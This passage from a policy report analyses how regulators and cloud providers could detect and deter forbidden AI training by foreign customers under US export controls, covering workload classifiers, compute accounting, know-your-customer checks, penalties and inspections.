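Customers may disguise their work. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and retrained the classifier against them, ending with 20 families of disguise. When tested on a family it had never seen, the classifier recognised training 95.2 per cent of the time on average, excluding attackers who had studied the classifier itself. Against those attackers, detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. Training spread over several chips was easier to catch, at 99.6 per cent or better, because the chips' traffic revealed it. But their largest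 machines had eight chips, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Detection may well get easier with scale, though these experiments can't establish that.

Detection should hold up for a physical reason. Training runs data through a model, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and then adjusts the weights. The second step takes about twice as many operations as the first, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as only processing it. A customer can spread that energy use out or train less, but it can't train the model without the second step.

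All this assumes that nobody has falsified the readings. A customer renting a server usually can't tamper with the provider's monitoring, but the provider could, for example by replaying readings from a permitted job while running a forbidden one. Rahman and Tajdari accept that, against a dishonest operator, their method needs hardware that protects the readings, signs them and verifies the monitoring program.

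One way around the problem is to measure a chip's power draw from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings. Using these recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They then tried four ways of disguising the work, three of which failed almost completely. The fourth mixed inference with a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights, and the classifier detected it 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Also checking for a brief dip in power raised the detection rate to at least 98 per cent.

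A regulator that owned such sensors would not have to trust the provider's readings, but it would need access to the building and probably continuous monitoring on site. Results from one chip in a laboratory may also not hold in a working data centre. A single meter for the whole site would be far easier to install, but it would measure only the total power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this reading as one dominant training run on top of many smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. The smaller jobs repeat their steps at rates similar to the large run's, so they leave faint signals in the same frequency range where an inspector would look for it.

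Applying the current rules takes a finer distinction than "training" versus "inference". If a classifier detects training, an operator in Japan still can't tell whether ByteDance is training a language model or a recommender system. Reinforcement learning combines training and inference, since a model produces large numbers of trial answers, which is inference, and its weights are adjusted in between. Developers now use this method heavily, but Rahman and Tajdari don't include a category for it in their list of ordinary training runs.

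### Counting operations

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer or a job has used. The basic formula is:

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. As an example, take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the revoked US executive order, completed in 90 days on H100 chips at 34 per cent utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and an H100 peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The number of chips is therefore:

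10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 × 7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 38,000

Heim and colleagues give around 60,000 chips for the same case, which does not follow from these inputs. Utilisation would have to be about 22 per cent to require that many. Even with the slower plug-in version of the H100, the answer would be only about 50,000. A provider that used the higher figure to decide which customers to examine would miss some that could cross the threshold.

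Three of the four terms are in the provider's billing records or the chip's specifications. The fourth, utilisation, is uncertain, but the provider can calculate the most operations a customer could have performed by assuming 100 per cent utilisation. At that unattainable rate, performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 13,000 H100s, or about 6,500 if the customer used 8-bit numbers. So a customer with 5,000 H100s for 90 days can't have crossed the threshold on that provider's machines, whatever it was doing. The provider can rule out nearly every customer this way without inspecting their work.

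The provider can measure usage more closely for the few customers above the ceiling. Counters on the chips record how many instructions they carry out, and traffic between nodes indicates which nodes are working on the same job. Even good measurements give only an upper limit on the compute used in a single training run, since some of the operations may have gone to failed experiments or other work.

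Disguising a training run also slows it down, so a developer would have to rent more chips and explain a larger bill, even if the disguise hid the training. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises cut training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent, depending on the method and the model. If those losses carried over to a large run, a developer would need roughly 53,000 to 125,000 H100s instead of 38,000 to finish in the same 90 days.

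Even without disguise, the run would use about 82 million chip-hours, which would bring in around $165 million in revenue at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. No provider could overlook a customer of that size, and few would want to find a reason to refuse it.

### What the provider cannot see

Confidential computing most clearly limits what the provider can see. Special hardware keeps a customer's code and data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. The chip can also produce a signed statement that the protection is working, which the customer checks before sending anything. In Amazon's version, as Lu describes it, maintenance staff have only a small set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Microsoft lets customers keep their own encryption keys.

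The protection covers code and data, but the provider can still do rough compute accounting by counting the chips, billing for the hours and measuring the electricity. Neither the provider nor a regulator can see whether the customer is training a model for drug discovery or for hacking. The same hardware could help both of them, because a customer could use it to prove one fact about a job, such as which dataset it used, without revealing the rest. In 2024, Heim and colleagues reported that nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

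Resellers hide the customer's identity from the company that owns the hardware, and a front company can deceive both the reseller and the owner if its staff pass their access to someone else. Technical data does little to identify the real user, because a training run looks the same whoever ordered it.

A customer can also divide its work among several providers, and each provider's records may then be accurate and complete without showing anything unusual. Bank regulators have long faced a similar problem with customers who split one large payment into several that fall below the reporting limit. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record each customer's rate of computing as well as the total. A customer that does part of a run with one provider and then moves to another will stay below the reporting threshold for total computing at each, but its rate may show that it had enough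 chips at each to complete a reportable run. Heim and colleagues also want providers to report in a standard form so that the figures can be added together. A government or a body working for one would have to do this, since competing providers don't normally share their customer lists.

### When it pays not to ask

The obvious weakness of the November rule's "knowledge" test is that it can discourage providers from investigating customers, because they might learn something that forces them to turn the business away. Suppose a provider expects to earn $20 million from a customer and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is a Chinese front. A proper investigation costs $50,000. If the provider investigates, it expects to lose $2.05 million, which is the $50,000 plus a 10 per cent chance of having to turn away $20 million. If it doesn't investigate, it loses nothing, provided that ignorance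 is a complete defence.

American law therefore treats some ignorance as knowledge. In the leading case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that this was wilful blindness, which requires the accused to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness and recklessness are not enough.

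BIS's own definition is somewhat wider, because it also covers a company that consciously disregards facts it already has. Its guidance warns exporters not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the goods for. Under the same guidance, an exporter that notices a warning sign has to look into it, but it has no general duty to check what a customer says unless there is a warning sign or an express requirement.

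The provider in the example sees a one-in-ten chance that its suspicion about the customer is right, which is hardly a high probability. If nothing else about the customer looks odd, the provider may be able to accept the contract without asking questions and without breaking any rule that depends on what it knows. BIS presumably meant its demand for "robust due diligence" in the November rule to close this gap. How far it does so depends on whether BIS treats failing to make a check as a breach in itself or only as evidence that the provider knew.

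Regulators can instead require screening directly, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did when it made licences for H200 sales to China conditional on "rigorous" screening of remote users. A company can break such a condition without serving a forbidden customer, so it has much less to gain from not asking who its users are. But BIS then has to judge whether the screening procedure was rigorous, and the company holds most of the evidence of how staff applied it.

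A reporting duty that covers only the training runs a provider knows about can discourage monitoring. A provider that installs a workload classifier may discover reportable activity it would otherwise have missed, so it takes on more legal risk than a provider without one.

### Usage figures, customer content and the Constitution

The simplest remedy would be to require providers to check what their customers are doing. Lu argues that the US Constitution limits how far Congress or BIS could go in requiring this, and that the limits depend mainly on whether the government wants usage figures or the customer's content.

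The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that police did not need a warrant to obtain a list of the numbers a person had dialled, because the telephone company recorded them for its own business. Lu thinks the same principle would probably apply to compute purchases and usage logs, which include the data needed for compute accounting.

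Customers probably have a stronger claim to privacy in their training data and code. The Supreme Court has become more protective of digital information, and in 2018 it refused to apply the third-party doctrine to long-term records of a mobile phone's location. Lu also considers encryption good evidence of a reasonable expectation of privacy, because the customer has deliberately tried to keep others out. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption creates no such expectation, because it resembles writing in a foreign language, which the police are free to translate. Lu's argument seems stronger after the recent cases, but no court has settled the question for cloud computing.

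The Fourth Amendment doesn't normally bind private companies, but it can when a company searches on the government's behalf. The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. American platforms must report such images if they find them but have no federal duty to look. Several appeals courts have held that platforms which choose to look are therefore acting privately. Lu concludes that the 2024 draft rule would likewise have been safe, because it required providers to report training runs they knew about but not to search. A law requiring providers to inspect training data would be much more open to challenge, particularly as there is no public sign that they do this for their own reasons.

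A duty to report what a provider already knows best survives a Fourth Amendment challenge, but it also rewards providers for not knowing. The solution is probably to require providers to gather and analyse information only where it is not content. Congress could oblige them to verify large customers and to keep and analyse usage figures, without requiring them to examine code or training data. Providers already monitor usage for performance and security, so they can cite their own business reasons for much of this work.

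A detailed enough recording of power use can reveal the content of a customer's computing work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers recovered a model's design and weights from physical traces. The US Supreme Court also held in 2001 that police need a warrant to scan a home with a thermal camera. A data centre is not a home, but a government-owned sensor on a customer's power supply raises a similar question.

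If a provider's classifier flags customer data that no employee has viewed, officials might also need a warrant to inspect it, though they could use the alert as grounds for seeking one. The analogy is to a case in which Google's software flagged a user's files as abuse images, and investigators opened them although no Google employee had. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the investigators needed a warrant, but other appeals courts have decided similar cases the other way.

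The First Amendment limits what the government can force a company to express. Courts usually allow compulsory disclosures in business if they are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. Lu expects that a report of how much compute a customer used and when would meet that test. A report on whether a customer's model could help criminals is legally riskier, because the provider would have to give an opinion. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software to decrypt customers' data would be compelled speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead terrorist's iPhone, but the government dropped the case before a higher court ruled.

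These limits matter much less for the November rule than for a domestic scheme, because the rule's threshold depends on usage figures and its targets are foreign companies renting chips outside the United States. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to a search in Mexico of property belonging to a Mexican citizen who had no significant voluntary connection to the United States. An operator in Japan is more likely to object that Japanese privacy law prevents it from handing over a customer's records.

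### What governments know that providers do not

The provider knows most about how customers use its machines, but a government may know more about who the customers are. Its intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants, and foreign governments can give it tax and company records that the provider could not obtain. Heim and colleagues expect that some orders to cut off a customer will be based on this kind of intelligence rather than on anything the provider has found.

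BIS also sees more of the market than any single provider. It has export licences and shipping records, and it can ask chip makers where they sent their products. If 5,000 chips went to a small company whose known data centre holds 1,000, BIS may notice before the company's cloud partners do. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, would also have given BIS a list of the largest clusters in the United States, because it required owners to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

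Electricity use is another source of information that does not depend on the provider's honesty. At 700 watts each, the 38,000 H100s in the earlier example draw about 27 megawatts before cooling, and someone has to supply that power. Much smaller sites are visible too. A rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system uses 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, so three racks exceed the European Union's 500-kilowatt threshold for energy reporting. An investigator can use power bills and energy reports to identify which buildings to ask about.

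A government can share what it knows with a company so that the company can't plausibly claim ignorance. BIS publishes the Entity List for this purpose, and it can also tell a company by private letter that a particular sale needs a licence. In August 2022, it told Nvidia this about A100 and H100 chips bound for China.

Warning a provider also carries risks. A detailed warning may expose an informant, while a vague one gives the provider little to act on. If the provider closes the account, the people behind it may rent elsewhere under another company's name, and investigators lose a customer they had been watching. Outside information also reveals little about how hard the provider tried to identify its customers. An intercepted message may prove that a tenant in Osaka was a front without showing whether anyone at the provider had tried to find out.

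## How can a regulator check providers' reports and make breaches costly?

A provider that cares only about money will serve a forbidden customer if the profit is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. With G for the profit, F for the penalty and p for the probability that the regulator catches the provider and makes it pay, a breach pays when:

G > p × F

Suppose a $200 million contract would earn the provider $50 million in profit. The maximum civil penalty under US export law is normally twice the value of the transaction, here $400 million. The provider breaks even when p, the probability of being penalised, is 50 ÷ 400, or 12.5 per cent. BIS therefore has to impose the maximum penalty on more than one such breach in eight for the expected penalty to exceed the profit.

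Because p covers proof as well as detection, BIS has to notice a quarter of all breaches if it can prove only half of those it notices. Penalties also arrive late. Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026) reports that the German engineering company made unlicensed shipments from September 2020 to September 2024 and agreed to pay only in June 2026. A provider that discounts future money at 8 per cent a year would treat a $400 million penalty six years away as about $252 million today, which raises the break-even probability to about 20 per cent.

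### What counts as the transaction

*Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* of the export regulations sets out how BIS calculates civil settlements. The legal maximum for each violation is twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum (about $374,000 in February 2026), whichever is greater. Within that limit, BIS starts from a base penalty, which is higher if the case is "egregious". That depends mainly on how deliberate the breach was, how much managers knew and how much harm it did. The table applies these rules to the $200 million contract.

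| Type of case | Base penalty if the company reported itself | Base penalty if BIS found out another way | Break-even probability for a company that stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to half the transaction value: $100 million | Up to the transaction value: $200 million | 25% |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum: $200 million | Up to the legal maximum: $400 million | 12.5% |

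These amounts are ceilings for the base penalty, which BIS then adjusts for things like concealment, cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance programme. Until September 2024, the ceiling for ordinary cases was far lower. Export Compliance Daily (2024) quotes Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, as saying that the base penalty for breaches a company had not reported was capped at $250,000, even if the transaction was worth a billion dollars. A provider with $50 million at stake could have ignored that penalty even if it was certain to be caught.

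It is unclear what counts as the "transaction" when a provider rents out compute. BIS normally takes a transaction's value from invoices and similar documents, and for leased goods it generally uses the value of the lease. If it can't establish a value that way, it may consider the goods' market value or the economic benefit to the company. But the November 2026 rule requires a licence for a shipment of chips or a change in their use, not for the rental contract.

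For an operator that rents out chips it already has, the closest comparison is a lease, which would value the transaction at $200 million. If BIS used the market value of the chips instead, the transaction's value would depend on the contract's length. At illustrative prices of $2 per chip-hour and $30,000 per H100, $200 million rents about 11,400 chips for one year or 3,800 for three. Those chips would be worth about $342 million in the first case and $114 million in the second, so the break-even probability would be 7 per cent or 22 per cent. When it finalises the rule, BIS could remove the doubt by stating which value it will use.

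*US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that David Peters, BIS's current head of enforcement, told Congress in February 2026 that the penalties were too low to deter violations. He compared the fixed sum with the $1.2 million maximum per violation for military exports. Raising the fixed sum to that level would hardly affect cloud contracts, because the alternative penalty of twice the transaction value already exceeds $1.2 million for any contract worth more than $600,000. Raising the multiple of the transaction value would have more effect.

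### Recent penalties and how the breaches came to light

Some recent penalties have reached the maximum. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for exports to a company on the Entity List. Peters called this the statutory maximum, which implies that the sales were worth about $126 million. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay BIS and the Justice Department a total of $140 million, about three times the roughly $45 million its illegal sales had brought in. At that rate, the provider in the example would pay about $620 million and break even at 8 per cent.

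The Cadence settlement also made cases easier to prove. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, points out that BIS relied both on what the company actually knew and on what it had reason to know, including what it was aware was highly probable. The export regulations had long defined knowledge this way, but Carlson regards BIS's use of the full definition as an escalation.

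Bosch paid much less, with a penalty of $36 million on sales of $72 million, according to Morales (2026), in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*. At that rate, the provider in the example would pay $100 million, and a breach would be profitable unless the chance of paying was above 50 per cent. However, Bosch's penalty is probably a poor guide to what a company would pay for hiding a breach. Bosch cooperated with investigators and became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, as Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports. Half the transaction value is also the maximum penalty in an ordinary case that a company reports itself.

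Cadence disclosed in 2021 that BIS had subpoenaed its records, and Applied Materials disclosed a subpoena from prosecutors in 2022, but public accounts do not explain what first made investigators suspicious. According to Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and trade risks, almost all of BIS's penalties over chip exports to China in early 2026 involved SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Anyone in the industry could have identified SMIC, so these cases are weak evidence that BIS could find a customer hiding behind a reseller. The Cadence case is more relevant because the buyer was a front for a Chinese military university, and some Cadence employees in China knew that.

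Enforcement of export controls on AI chips has consisted mainly of criminal cases against smugglers. *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) notes that a wilful breach can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. In August 2025, prosecutors in California charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. According to the complaint, an American export officer in Singapore could not confirm that one consignment had arrived, and the supposed customer was not at its stated address. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports that included 400 A100 chips, and agents stopped two further shipments. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a company owner in Texas had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, some of which workers had relabelled with an invented brand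 name.

In a still larger case in March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring American servers worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet summarizing American reporting on chip tracking. Prosecutors alleged that the group had set up dummy servers in a warehouse to fool auditors.

None of these cases involved renting out compute, and there appears to have been no public penalty for that yet. The lack of penalties is weak evidence of how strict BIS will be, because most such rentals were legal until November 2026. The best-known investigation of a cloud company, Megaspeed of Singapore, began under the older rules.

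For many foreign operators, losing access to American chips would be worse than a fine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can deny a company export privileges, and in the November rule it also threatens to add foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List. This gives BIS power over an operator with no American assets to seize. The threat is less credible against a hyperscaler, since cutting one off would harm thousands of innocent customers.

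### A know-your-customer procedure for compute

Large penalties do not deter much if nobody finds the forbidden customer. The most detailed early proposal for making providers look came from Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a longer paper by the two researchers who had submitted the comment to BIS. Their procedure has six steps:

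1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, initially at about the amount used to train the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4, and reviews it regularly. Providers track each customer's running total, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent. Customers must complete the checks before they cross the threshold or lose access.
2. The provider collects the customer's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and lists of directors. For key staff and beneficial owners, it also collects names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers.
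3. The provider checks these details against American and foreign government registries. It also asks in general terms what the compute is for and, where relevant, investigates anyone to whom the customer will sublet it.
4. The provider compares the customer with "high-risk" profiles defined by the government. Warning signs could include an owner on the Entity List, unclear funding, large data flows to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than current leading models need. It reports any match to the government.
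5. The provider keeps monitoring usage and repeats its assessment if the customer buys more than expected or uses the chips in a way that doesn't fit the stated purpose.
6. The provider refuses or suspends service where the rules require it, and keeps records of customers it turned away as well as those it accepted.

Egan and Heim also propose that providers compare information, so that a customer can't split a large job among several of them. Antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. The technique would not link two front companies that used different names and documents.

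The proposal is narrower than the 2024 draft rule, which would have required identity checks for foreign customers of any size. The high threshold keeps costs down and lets providers investigate each customer properly, but it would miss customers that matter under the November rule. A customer at that rule's limit could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, less than half the usual estimate for training GPT-4. A provider would therefore need a second threshold, based on the number of chips rented at one time.

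Egan and Heim expected a new federal register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, to make shell companies easier to trace. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it. A front company registered in Delaware can therefore tell a cloud provider who owns it without having to report its owners to the government.

### What banks' experience suggests

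Egan and Heim took most of their procedure from the rules against money laundering. American regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. A fairly small penalty can evidently change companies' behaviour if they had expected none.

Banks now arguably report too much. They and other American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. A bank risks a penalty if it fails to report a criminal but loses almost nothing by reporting an innocent customer, so it has an incentive to report when in doubt. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this problem in 2011 and called it "crying wolf". In his model, banks report weaker suspicions as fines rise, and beyond some point investigators learn less from the larger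 number of reports. Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

Some evidence suggests that investigators ignore most of the reports banks file. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, published a survey in which a median of 4 per cent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The true rate of use is probably higher, since investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank, and the institute's members want lighter reporting duties. But even if the rate were several times higher, most reports would show no sign of being used.

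Over-reporting should be a much smaller problem for compute if the threshold is high. If 200 customers were above it, an official could read a full report on each one. Over-reporting would become a bigger problem if the government set a low threshold or told providers to report every alarm from a workload classifier.

TD Bank's case shows that a company can have a formal compliance programme and still leave most of its transactions unmonitored. In October 2024, the bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it had failed to monitor 92 per cent of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one of them gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. The bank held down compliance spending while its business grew, even though its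 regulators and its own auditors repeatedly warned it about the monitoring.

TD Bank's regulators could send examiners into the bank, which gave them far more access than BIS has to a cloud provider. They still let the problem continue for years after they found it, so better information would not be enough for BIS unless it was also willing to act on it. In addition to the fine, one regulator capped the size of the bank's American business, much as BIS might cut off an operator's supply of chips.

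Banking also gives an idea of the cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial firms spent $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in 2022. The proposed 2024 budget for the Treasury's financial crime agency was $229 million, less than a hundredth as much, though this understates the government's share because other agencies supervise banks too. Checks on compute should cost far less in total because they would apply to few customers, but the split would probably be similar, with companies doing most of the checking and a small agency trying to judge how well they do it.

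### Records and inspections

The simplest way to make a provider's reports verifiable is to require it to keep records, which would cost little to store. The export regulations already require parties to an export to keep their records for five years and produce them on request, and BIS amended the record-keeping part of the regulations in the November rule. American providers have no comparable general duty to record the identities of customers they serve from the United States.

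Records help an investigator reconstruct a breach, but a dishonest provider can alter them once an investigation starts. The regulator could guard against this cheaply by having the provider send it a cryptographic hash of its customer files each month. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The regulator would learn nothing about the customers from the hashes but could later tell whether the provider had rewritten a file. The hashes wouldn't help if the original entry was false.

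Inspectors could find some of those false entries by repeating the provider's checks on customers chosen at random. If they reinvestigated 10 per cent of large customers each year, a forbidden customer with a three-year contract would have a 27 per cent chance of being chosen at least once (1 − 0.9³). If the second investigation exposed half of all front companies, the chance of discovery would be about 14 per cent. That would be just enough to deter the provider in the first example if BIS could prove every case and imposed the maximum penalty, but not if it treated the case as ordinary. With 200 large customers, the 20 reinvestigations a year would cost about $1 million at $50,000 each.

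That is a small amount even for BIS. Its enforcement arm had $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and its cases brought in $192 million in penalties, much of it from Cadence. Peters described its resources as "spread thin", and the president's budget proposed a 123 per cent increase. People who can trace a company's owners across several countries are probably scarcer than money.

Inspectors can also check for missing chips. If 1 per cent of the chips in a large data centre are missing, a random sample of 300 serial numbers has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This check would catch an operator that had resold its chips to a smuggler, but not one that had kept every chip and rented them to the wrong customer.

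The timing of an inspection should also be unpredictable, because an operator that knows the date can move evidence beforehand. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes this argument about a bill whose committee version refers to "periodic" on-site audits, though Rehman disclaims any legal expertise. An operator with warning could also set up dummy servers like those alleged in the March 2026 case.

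Inspections face their main legal obstacle abroad, where BIS generally needs the foreign government's consent to check goods. In the United States, it can subpoena records. Since October 2022, when a government keeps refusing to cooperate, BIS's policy has been to restrict exports to the companies it can't check as a result, and eventually to put them on the Entity List. These checks were designed to establish whether goods had arrived and who had them. To check compute access at a data center in Osaka, for example, an inspector would also need the operator's tenant records.

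### Comparing chips, customers and electricity

To hide a customer, an operator has to make several sets of figures agree. Chip makers and export records indicate how many chips it bought. Its customer records should account for all of the chips' capacity, and its electricity use should roughly match the amount of work the chips do. BIS could compare these figures without looking at any customer's data.

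Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100s and secretly rents 3,000 of them to a Chinese developer. If it reports those 3,000 as idle, its electricity bill will be too high for the use it reports, since they draw about 2.1 megawatts at full power before cooling and far less when idle. If it says that a Japanese bank is using them, the bank's accounts should show payments of about $50 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, so the operator would need the bank's help to keep up the lie.

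The comparison would miss a front company that pays for the chips itself, because all the figures would match. It would also be less precise in practice than in the example, because operators keep spare chips, use some themselves and buy second-hand equipment, and power use varies with the type of work. It is most useful for choosing which operators to inspect.

Most of the cost would be analysts' time, since governments and companies already hold the data. The November rule's reporting condition for American-owned companies in the five higher-risk countries will add some information, but no general US rule requires foreign operators to submit customer and electricity figures that could be compared. Chip makers may volunteer help. Nvidia announced larger export-control and national security programmes on 30 November 2026, the same week its chief executive was due to testify before Congress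 (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

### Checking where chips are

A chip can help prove its location by exchanging messages with a computer whose position is known. The computer sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the computer measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem more distant, but can't make a chip in Shanghai answer a computer in Osaka that quickly. The method fails if somebody extracts the key and uses it in another device.

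The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check whether exported chips had gone to forbidden destinations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, lists location signals, inspections and company attestations as possible methods. An attestation is only the company's word, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on which method the Commerce Department chose.

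The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia did not confirm this, and nothing is in writing. Some of the bill's supporters also have a financial interest in it, including three companies that develop location technology and wrote to congressional leaders in favour of it, according to Sputnik's summary. Feasibility seems a weaker objection than cost, since the basic method needs only a key and a timer, but securing the key and running the service worldwide would cost money.

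As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law but was being considered for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The committee version that Rehman quotes would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips.

Location checks would help against smuggling but do almost nothing to enforce the November rule, because a chip that an operator in Osaka rents to a developer in Beijing is still where it is supposed to be. Better location checks might make remote access more attractive to Chinese developers by making smuggled chips harder to use.

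### Rewards for insiders and leniency for companies

Employees often know things that files and sensors can't reveal, such as how carefully the compliance team checked a customer. Egan and Heim therefore suggest paying employees who report violations. The American whistleblower programme for money-laundering and sanctions violations pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. At those rates, a $400 million penalty would bring an informant $40 million to $120 million, enough to outweigh the risk of losing a career.

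The government would pay rewards only after collecting a penalty, so the rewards themselves need not cost taxpayers anything. However, investigators would have to sort through mistaken and malicious tips, and informants in foreign data centres might break local secrecy laws or lack protection against dismissal.

Export controls do not have their own reward programme. BIS said in 2023 that people who reported export violations might qualify for rewards through the Treasury's programme, but eligibility depends on a link to another case. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in 2025, would create a programme at BIS with similar rewards, but it does not appear to have become law.

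BIS also tries to get companies to report their own violations, and it treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant one as an aggravating factor. Suppose a provider discovers that it has served a forbidden customer under the $200 million contract. If BIS treats the case as ordinary, the penalty would be up to $100 million if the provider reported the violation and up to $200 million if it were caught, so silence would be cheaper unless the chance of being caught was above 50 per cent. If the aggravating factor raised the penalty for being caught to $400 million, reporting would be cheaper once that chance was above 25 per cent.

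Leniency therefore works best when companies already expect to be caught, and rewards for insiders would help create that expectation. A manager who knows that any of ten colleagues could earn $40 million by reporting to BIS has a strong reason to report first. The prospect of avoiding criminal charges, as Bosch did, strengthens that reason, and the government gives up very little by offering it.

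Companies also need to know what the rules are. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that penalties have been rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Egan and Heim wanted regulators to help companies comply as well as punish them. Such help matters for the November rule because many of the operators it affects are outside the United States and may never have dealt with BIS.

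### Would strict duties send customers abroad?

The objection that restrictions send customers elsewhere applies to identity checks too. Egan and Heim accept that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy might move to countries with lighter rules, and the United States would no longer be able to monitor them.

The cost of the checks is unlikely to drive many large customers away, since a $50,000 investigation is 0.025 per cent of a $200 million contract. Customers are more likely to object to delays, to handing over their directors' home addresses, or to the risk that the government will learn about a secret project. A high threshold limits these problems to a few companies, most of which already negotiate such large orders with a sales team. Some customers would leave because they expected to fail the checks, which is the purpose of the rule.

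Egan and Heim mainly reply that the United States can influence foreign providers through the supply of chips. It would start with diplomacy, especially in Europe and Japan, and keep the threat of withholding chips in reserve. They also propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and names countries that fail to meet them. Their reply seems strong as long as foreign providers depend on American chips, but it would weaken if Chinese manufacturers could supply enough competitive chips to data centres abroad.

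Since November 2026 the rule on remote access has restricted only data centres outside the United States, so part of the relocation risk is now that business will move into the country rather than out of it. A general duty to identify large customers of data centres in the United States would narrow that difference and give providers in Japan or Malaysia less reason to complain that the United States asks more of them than of its own companies.

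## How do regulated companies gain influence over their regulator?

Penalties and inspections deter breaches only if officials are willing to use them, and the companies those officials supervise can influence whether they are. A cloud provider might argue for a higher threshold, supply the figures an agency relies on, or hire the official who wrote the rule. Much of this is legal, and some of it improves the rules. It becomes regulatory capture when companies steer regulation away from the public interest and towards their own.

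There is no good evidence so far that cloud companies have captured BIS. But the risk is real, because BIS depends on them for information and a single decision can be worth more to a provider than the agency spends on enforcement in a year.

### Telling capture from lobbying, error and disagreement

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the process or result by which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The definition covers both what the law requires and how officials apply it. Under their test, anyone who alleges capture should:

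1. set out an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Ordinary lobbying often fails the second step, because the company loses the argument or persuades officials to adopt a better rule. An official's mistake may help the industry, but it fails the third step if no company did anything to cause it. Honest disagreement is usually about the first step. For example, one official may think that selling chips abroad strengthens the United States and another that it strengthens China, and either can reach that view without a company's encouragement.

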